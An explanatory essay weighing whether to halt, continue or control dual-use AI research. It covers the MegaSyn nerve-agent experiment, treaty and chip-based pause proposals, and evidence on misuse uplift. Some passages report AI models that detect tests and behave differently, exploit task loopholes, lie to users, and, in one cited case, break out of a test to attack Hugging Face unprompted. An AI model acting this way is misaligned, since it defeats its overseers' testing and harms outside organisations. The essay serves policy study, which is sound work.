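# Dual-use AI research: whether to stop it, continue it, or continue it under security controls

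## What dual-use AI research is, and what it would mean to secure it

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for good or for serious harm. A good deal of artificial intelligence (AI) research is dual-use, because a program that helps a chemist design medicines or an engineer repair software may also help an attacker. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to stop this work, continue it as it is, or continue it under tighter security. A case published in 2022 drew attention to the problem far outside the field.

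Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science may affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak at the 2021 meeting about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. The company's scientists say they had never thought about it. Their program, MegaSyn, invents new molecules and scores each one with models that predict what it will do in the body. Ordinarily, predicted activity against a disease target raises the score and predicted toxicity lowers it. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made predicted toxicity raise the score too, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*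 reports that in less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included VX, other known warfare agents, and many new molecules that the models predicted to be even more toxic.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. Nobody made any of the molecules, but according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers pointed out that many firms synthesise chemicals to order with few checks. The pair wrote up the work for *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College and Cédric Invernizzi. They withheld details of the method,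 and Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut more.

The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic, which limits what the number shows. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that practice had repeatedly proved harder than theory in past weapons programmes. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) considered the whole worry unreasonable, given how many chemical agents the world already has. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug design, gives the narrower interpretation that the experiment showed how easily a tool built for therapy can be redirected towards toxic molecules. The switch took little more than a change of sign in the program's objective. This interpretation seems right, and it would hold even if all the new molecules proved harmless.

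### What counts as dual use

Export-control law uses the term more narrowly. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, contrasts this with a US policy on pathogen research, which also counts dangers to public health, crops, animals and the environment. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language software, defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes both accidental harm, such as a translation program reproducing gender stereotypes, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

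Neither approach quite covers AI. The civilian-military test leaves out misuse by ordinary criminals, and a test of malice leaves out unintended damage by AI systems, which is one of the things people now fear most from AI research. The broader wording above therefore includes any research whose results can serve both ends.

Three kinds of AI research raise the question most sharply. One is models for biology and chemistry, such as MegaSyn. Researchers have used AI to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first such design at the scale of a whole genome. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's reading of an international scientific assessment, concludes from this that such capabilities exist whatever safeguards developers put on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached). Many of the specialised tools are already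 in circulation.

The danger of such a tool depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the AI system than with the other means available. Urbina and Ekins did not measure uplift. To do so, they would have had to compare people who had the program with people who had only a library and a search engine, and follow both groups well beyond the stage of producing a list of structures. Von Csefalvay's objection is essentially that the uplift is small.

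Models that find and exploit software flaws are another kind. The beneficial and harmful work are nearly identical until the last step, when someone either repairs the flaw or uses it to break in. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release on the same international assessment, reports that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. The competition result is evidence of ability and the markets are evidence of demand, but neither measures uplift. The markets come closer, since criminals presumably would not pay for tools that didn't help them.

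Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reserves the term for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead treats it as a spectrum, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At the mundane end, companies have for years had models write code that filters data or speeds up arithmetic on their chips. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that one the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do it but might soon.

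The dual use of such research is less direct than that of a toxicity model. The research makes models more capable in general, and a more capable model may be better at chemistry and at breaking into computers even if no one aimed for either.

### What the research produces

Securing AI research means securing what it produces: ideas, code, data, model weights, and access to a running model. These differ greatly in how easily others can copy them and whether anyone can take them back.

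Ideas are the hardest to secure. The central idea of the Urbina experiment fits in a sentence, and the researchers had to reveal it for their warning to make sense, even if they withheld every technical detail. Code and data take slightly more effort to pass on, but copies are free and perfect, and removing a file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Restricting access to MegaSyn itself would also have achieved little, because similar open-source software was readily available and MegaSyn's training molecules came from a public database.

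Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Training a frontier model takes large data centres with thousands of specialised chips, but the resulting weights can be copied to a storage device or over a network. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without repeating the training, so weights are the most concentrated form in which AI research can leak. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a little further training on chosen examples) or jailbreaking (using prompts designed to bypass its refusals).

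Giving users access to a running model is different because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The developer can refuse requests, record them, limit their number, or close a user's account. It can't take back answers the model has already given, but it can still withdraw the model.

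Computing power is also relevant, although it is an input to the research rather than a product of it. CFG points out that data, algorithms and finished models are intangible and easy to share, while chips are physical objects that can be counted and traced. Much of the interest in regulating AI through its hardware comes from this difference.

Restriction can therefore be partial. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the release of research into what is released, when, and to whom. They also observed that few laboratories publish everything needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

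### Where security could apply in the life of a model

Harm from an AI model is easiest to prevent before the research behind it starts. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested an early risk assessment, modeled on the boards that review medical experiments on human subjects. They acknowledged that this is difficult because much AI research develops very general abilities, and no one can list at the outset how people will use them. A reviewer can still ask what to publish once the results are ready. Few researchers seem to be in the habit of asking such questions. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language software, Kaffee and colleagues found that 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and nearly a third took no steps against misuse. Only 48 people completed the survey, and they had chosen to take part, so concern across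 the field may well be lower.

Training creates a model's weights, so protection against theft has to be ready by the time training starts. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first phase of learning) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The same objection applies to any security measure that a company both sets and verifies itself. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model, and again when it starts using the model internally.

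Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it to customers, and recursive self-improvement would take place during this internal use. Security measures at this stage can limit what the model may do inside the company. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, and Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Outside assessors working within the company can examine the model during the wait.

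The developer may next give access only to selected users. After their experiment, Urbina and his co-authors proposed waiting lists, with a check of each applicant's credentials, and an API that could cap the number of molecules a user generates at once. General release opens the model to anyone with an account, so developers rely more on monitoring requests than on choosing users. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further safeguards at release and in later monitoring, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, supports this layering but reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A developer who discovers such a failure can still repair or withdraw the model.

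Open weights remove that option, and the last point of control is the decision to upload. Misuse becomes harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Not every model passes through all these stages. An academic group may go straight from training to open weights, with no stage in between at which anyone could apply a control.

### Theft, misuse and the model itself

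The word "security" covers protection against several dangers, including theft and misuse. Theft means that an outsider or an employee takes the model's weights. The thief can then retrain the model and strip out its safeguards, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. Defences include guarded computers, limits on which staff can reach the weights, and delays, such as Anthropic's, while these protections are fixed. Misuse means that a user with ordinary access asks the model for help with an attack. The defences are refusals, monitoring and identity checks.

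A model can cause harm without being stolen or misused. If it can run programs or use the internet on its own, it may act in ways its developers never intended. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), this danger depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Testing helps only partly, because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP).

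A defence against one of these dangers may be useless against another. Even the best protection against theft does not stop a paying customer from using a model to write a computer virus, and the strictest customer checks do not stop a model from causing damage during training, before it has any customers. Open-weight release removes the problem of theft but makes misuse as hard to control as it can be. Anyone who proposes to "secure" AI research should therefore specify which dangers they want to guard against.

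### Three positions, and mixtures of them

Some people want a freeze on frontier development, which would halt the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Others want development to continue without new restrictions. They also want safer systems, but they don't want governments to decide how fast developers may work. A third group wants development to continue under stronger controls. They expect more capable models to come, and would attach conditions to how developers train, use, share and release them.

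Few people hold one of these positions without qualification. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column against government limits, grants that AI poses real risks and asks for evidence before politicians act on them. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", yet he wants the whole industry to slow down and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

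Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. In the meantime, he supports several of Amodei's controls. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. The question is worth asking anyone in this debate, because the answer would show whether they think a halt would be wrong or only that it would fail.

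Ekins's position is also hard to classify. He has recommended regulation that limits access to tools like his own, and he now asks whether he should have run his experiment at all. He also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

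## The case for stopping frontier development

People can believe that AI research does a great deal of good and still want to halt it at the frontier, because they believe nobody could reverse the worst possible outcome. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this argument at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They accept that advanced AI might also bring mass unemployment, wars, new biological weapons or harsher police states, but they think humanity would probably survive these and might not survive a system able to take control away from people permanently.

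As evidence that the danger is real, advocates of stopping cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that even 10% is far more than anyone accepts elsewhere, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The survey responses are opinions that can't be checked against any past superintelligence. The argument would be nearly as strong if the chance were 1%, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the chance is negligible.

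Supporters add that nobody can yet show that a much more capable system would be safe. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions of weights that determine a model's behaviour, and no one can tell from them how the model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that current models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, exploit loopholes in their tasks, and lie to users, although developers try to prevent all of this. Jailbreaks seem less relevant than the other two examples, because they show users defeating a model's training rather than a model pursuing aims of its own. No one can predict a new model's capabilities before training it, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people may discover a dangerous threshold only after passing it.

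A worried company could stop by itself, and some companies have paused parts of their work for a few weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains that a company that stopped alone could lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carried on, leaving the world no safer. Investors have also put in money expecting rapid progress. By one estimate, Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

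Supporters want a halt that binds everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses the choice as a game between two countries. A country that stops alone makes itself vulnerable, but both gain if both stop, provided that each has time to respond if the other cheats. Most of the practical design of a halt goes into ensuring that they have that time.

Scher and colleagues also want the halt to come early. Until a dangerous model exists, governments need to control only training, which takes thousands of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once such a model exists, controls on training matter less and governments have to police its use as well. The MIRI group thinks stronger defences are no substitute for a halt, because some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may continue to take far fewer resources than any protection against them.

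### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for independent audits before training and for governments to track large stocks of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

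No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, was among those who thought it drew attention away from present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected that six months was far too short because making such systems safe might take decades.

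In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio, Wozniak, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the businessman Richard Branson. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement did not name a period or a model, so it did not make clear how anyone would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

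In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence in the British Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has yet enacted such a ban.

Supporters of a halt disagree about when it should start. Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause under a scenario it calls Plan A. In the version that *Agreements Have a Clock* examines, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. The MIRI group would stop well before AI reaches that level, because AI as good as the best human researchers could presumably do AI research itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a milder proposal in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist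 urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants companies to agree on limits that none will cross until researchers can monitor models better, but he did not say what the first limit should be.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty, with articles and commentary. It would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones without approval. People could keep using existing models, but further training of any one model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

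The computing ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. The group would rather limit what models can do, but no one can predict that in advance, so it chose to limit computation, which inspectors can measure. This also helps with the difficulty of defining superintelligence. The draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for, so it presumes that anyone who breaks the computing limits without authorisation is trying to build it.

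To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computing power. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to consent in writing, on site, before the run began. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could suspend the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could also exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

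These rules would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The draft would therefore require each country to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just under the cap could therefore run small experiments in private but would need a long time to break the main ban.

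In the declared facilities, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. They could also slow the connections between chips, because current training methods need far faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The group compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of more than 700 nuclear facilities, but adds that precedents show that such inspection is possible, not that it will work for AI.

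The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² within five years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft would therefore forbid research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, while allowing narrow applications.

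Enforcement would depend on knowing who the researchers are. The group believes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and offer protection to whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers another method, using automatic filters to scan all inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. These filters would also scan ordinary users' requests, which is a large intrusion on privacy for the sake of catching a few researchers.

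### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed enforcing a freeze on frontier development by restricting which chips are made. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus.

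Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Training changes the weights step by step, and Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes how every processor has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. In inference the weights stay fixed, and the chips mainly read them repeatedly to produce each piece of the answer. Ordinary AI chips can do both. An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs, and its makers could also set it to run only models that had passed safety tests. Holliday claims that training on such chips would be impractical, no matter how many someone had. An AI system trying to train its successor would face the same limit, so the chips would block recursive self-improvement by that route.

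The strictest version builds one model's weights into the circuit, where nobody can change them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an existing example, the Taalas HC1, and credits it with ten times the performance of a general AI chip. Few customers want such a chip while models go out of date so quickly. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a freeze would remove this drawback, because an approved model would stay current for years.

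The halt would begin before there were enough inference-only chips to replace the training-capable ones. Until then, governments would find and register the training-capable chips already in use and verify that their owners used them only to run models. As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire the old ones. Some might be kept at internationally governed sites for openly declared research, which the three authors call scientific preserves. Countries could continue to profit from existing AI throughout.

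A few governments could enforce the change in production because few companies can make the equipment. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a sale of $400 million is much easier to trace than one of $40,000. The United States already restricts exports of chips and chip-making equipment, but a hardwired pause would have to limit production everywhere, including in the United States.

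MIRI's draft would let factories keep making chips that can train AI models, and rely on inspectors to watch them. The advantage of the hardwired pause is that the number of such chips would fall every year, which should slowly make the inspectors' job easier.

### Existing chips and secret projects

Both plans depend at first on finding the chips that already exist. Fithian thinks most of them will be easy to trace, because they are expensive and businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. He also emphasises that any useful violation would have to be large. Training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, this is more than a thousand times MIRI's limit. A cheat would have to run that many chips while persuading everyone that they were being used for something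 else.

Tax records should work well against companies that hide chips, but less well against a government that wants to hide its own, since it also keeps the records. Scher and colleagues admit that a state might undermine its own search. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They propose adding electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that no check on monitored chips can rule out research in a secret data centre.

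*The Closing Window* reports that the number of chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly, and that companies and small groups publish methods for training one model across scattered sites. MIRI's draft legally covers such training because it counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but finding these clusters would be a separate problem.

A freeze can survive more cheating if the cheater needs longer to succeed. If the world keeps making chips that can train AI during the halt, a country that breaks away can use more of them and finish sooner, leaving its rivals less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* judges any agreement by this reaction time. For this reason, MIRI's draft would allow limits on yearly chip production. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, perhaps a decade, but MIRI rejected this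 because it wants people to keep the benefits of current AI.

### Better algorithms on fewer machines

Algorithmic progress is a harder objection to answer than hidden hardware, especially for the hardwired pause. If training requirements kept falling threefold a year, they would fall almost 60,000-fold in ten years, and two chips could repeat a run that once took 100,000. Repeating Astra would not advance the frontier, but someone with a few thousand hidden chips could go far beyond it. Progress would probably slow during a freeze, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but no one can say by how much. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

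This makes MIRI's proposed ban on research seem more necessary, because a hardware freeze alone would stop working at some unknown point. But a research ban has to control ideas, which are the hardest product of research to secure. The small number of experts is only partly reassuring, because everyone can use an insight once one of them publishes it.

A model can also improve without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes methods that reach frontier abilities by using more computing power each time the model runs, such as by letting it reason longer. Inference-only chips would be well suited to these methods. Restricting the chips to approved models would limit the danger, provided safety tests covered what each model could do with much more computing power than usual. MIRI's approved list omits these methods because it covers only those that change a model's weights. Scher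 and colleagues acknowledge that the trend toward such methods could weaken their plan, and cite it as another reason to act soon.

### How a freeze would end

The MIRI group would lift the freeze once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also wants strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. All this might take decades. The group thinks a five-year halt could substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough.

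Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. This is a serious difficulty for anyone relying on automated research, but it also creates one for the freeze, because if human researchers need better models to study, a ban on building them could delay the evidence needed to lift the ban.

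Critics of pauses fear that unused chips and ideas would accumulate during a halt, so that abilities might jump as soon as it ended, and that governments that foresaw the jump might keep extending the halt. The hardwired pause should soften the jump, because factories would have to start making training-capable chips again before anyone could use them on a large scale. But its authors warn that, during the pause, the companies whose models were approved could become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them.

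A freeze could also collapse before anyone chose to end it. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part of the plan. In their Mint article, he and his co-authors conclude that a properly implemented pause would probably last, but caution that American and Chinese policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating. Scher and colleagues expect that if evidence of a secret project appeared, leaders might have to choose between the risk that the project would succeed and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

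## The case for continuing without new restrictions

People who would let AI research continue without new restrictions argue that restrictions would prevent little harm, cause worse harm, or bind only the countries that obeyed them. They rarely argue that the research is harmless. Academic and open-source researchers mostly defend open science and question how much danger a release adds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to prepare society for misuse rather than deny people access to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warns about concentrated power, and President Donald Trump warns about losing to China. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. Nearly everyone who makes them supports some kind of control.

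### Openness and outside scrutiny

The scientific argument for openness is that people outside a company can study and repair only what they can access. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Anyone who has the weights can inspect how a model works, test it for dangers, and adapt it without sending private data to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as one group's simulation of human behaviour, which needed a model that would produce toxic speech.

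Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Outsiders have often found harms that developers missed.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't tell where a model's biases came from using the weights alone. That also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Several of the 25 authors worked for companies that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their list of benefits is convincing, but whether to release a particular model also depends on how much harm the release would add.

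### How to measure marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and describes how society already defends against it. The analyst then presents evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions behind the assessment.

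Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, are already common, and mail filters catch many of them whether a person or a program wrote them. An open model increases the risk only if its messages get past the filters more often, or fool more readers, than the ones criminals send now.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is what the attacker would use otherwise. This might be a search engine, an older open model, or a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail. In an experiment, the comparison group represents the baseline. It usually consists of people with only the internet, since comparing against people with no help at all would exaggerate the uplift. The choice of outcome matters just as much. A quiz about viruses is easy to run, but someone may pass it and still be unable to grow a cell, so the outcome measured should be as close to the real harm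 as safety allows.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger. The group's method doesn't always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too. But they judged the risk of fake sexual images to be considerable, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone.

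It also has gaps, some of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The baseline also shifts, because each public model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. Each release in a long series could therefore add little risk while the series as a whole adds a great deal.

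*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. It also warns that a comparison on release day misses the effects of users later fine-tuning the model and weakening its protections. Claims that marginal risk is small or large therefore often lack the measurements needed to support them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

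At least one good study in biology has measured whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

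The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. If 6.6% is the true rate for beginners without AI, the upper end of the interval would mean a rate of about 17% with it.

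The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished it about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) again includes no effect. The models were worst at DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

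This result is the best evidence for the claim that models add little in biology. The same models did very well on written tests of biological knowledge, so anyone who judged the danger from those tests would have overestimated it, as a panel of forecasters did when it expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

But the trial did not test trained biologists or well-funded groups. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have done better. Participants also got OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and it was the newest model for most of that remaining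 time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What has changed since the trial

Models have become considerably more capable since then, and some developers now report more serious findings. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI classed a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026 as a precaution, and placed GPT-6 Astra at the more serious "Critical" level in September. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results on cyber tasks above the trend since 2024.

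None of this evidence measures uplift as the Hong trial did. A company's threshold finding combines test results with the company's own judgement, and a precautionary classification may mean only that the company couldn't rule the danger out. A simulated attack can show that a model can carry out the steps, but not how it would do against defenders who notice and respond, or how much it would add to the tools attackers already have. In biology, the small effect found in 2025 may have grown, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models that would show by how much.

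Evidence also comes from outside simulations. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, describes how an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. This shows that models can now breach real organisations, but it is weaker evidence about misuse because no criminal was directing the model. One could also argue that the danger has so far come from closed laboratories rather than from open research. Leicht, who himself worries about government control, calls that argument dishonest. He thinks the worst incidents have come from the leading companies only because nobody else has such capable models yet.

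In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the cyber evidence. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. A model's skill at finding flaws therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

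This is a fair reply, but it depends on defenders using the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The 2024 assessment that marginal cyber risk was low was also based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not change the balance dramatically. It needs to be redone given what models can do now.

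### Resilience instead of denial

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took time to spread. They think "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, would fail.

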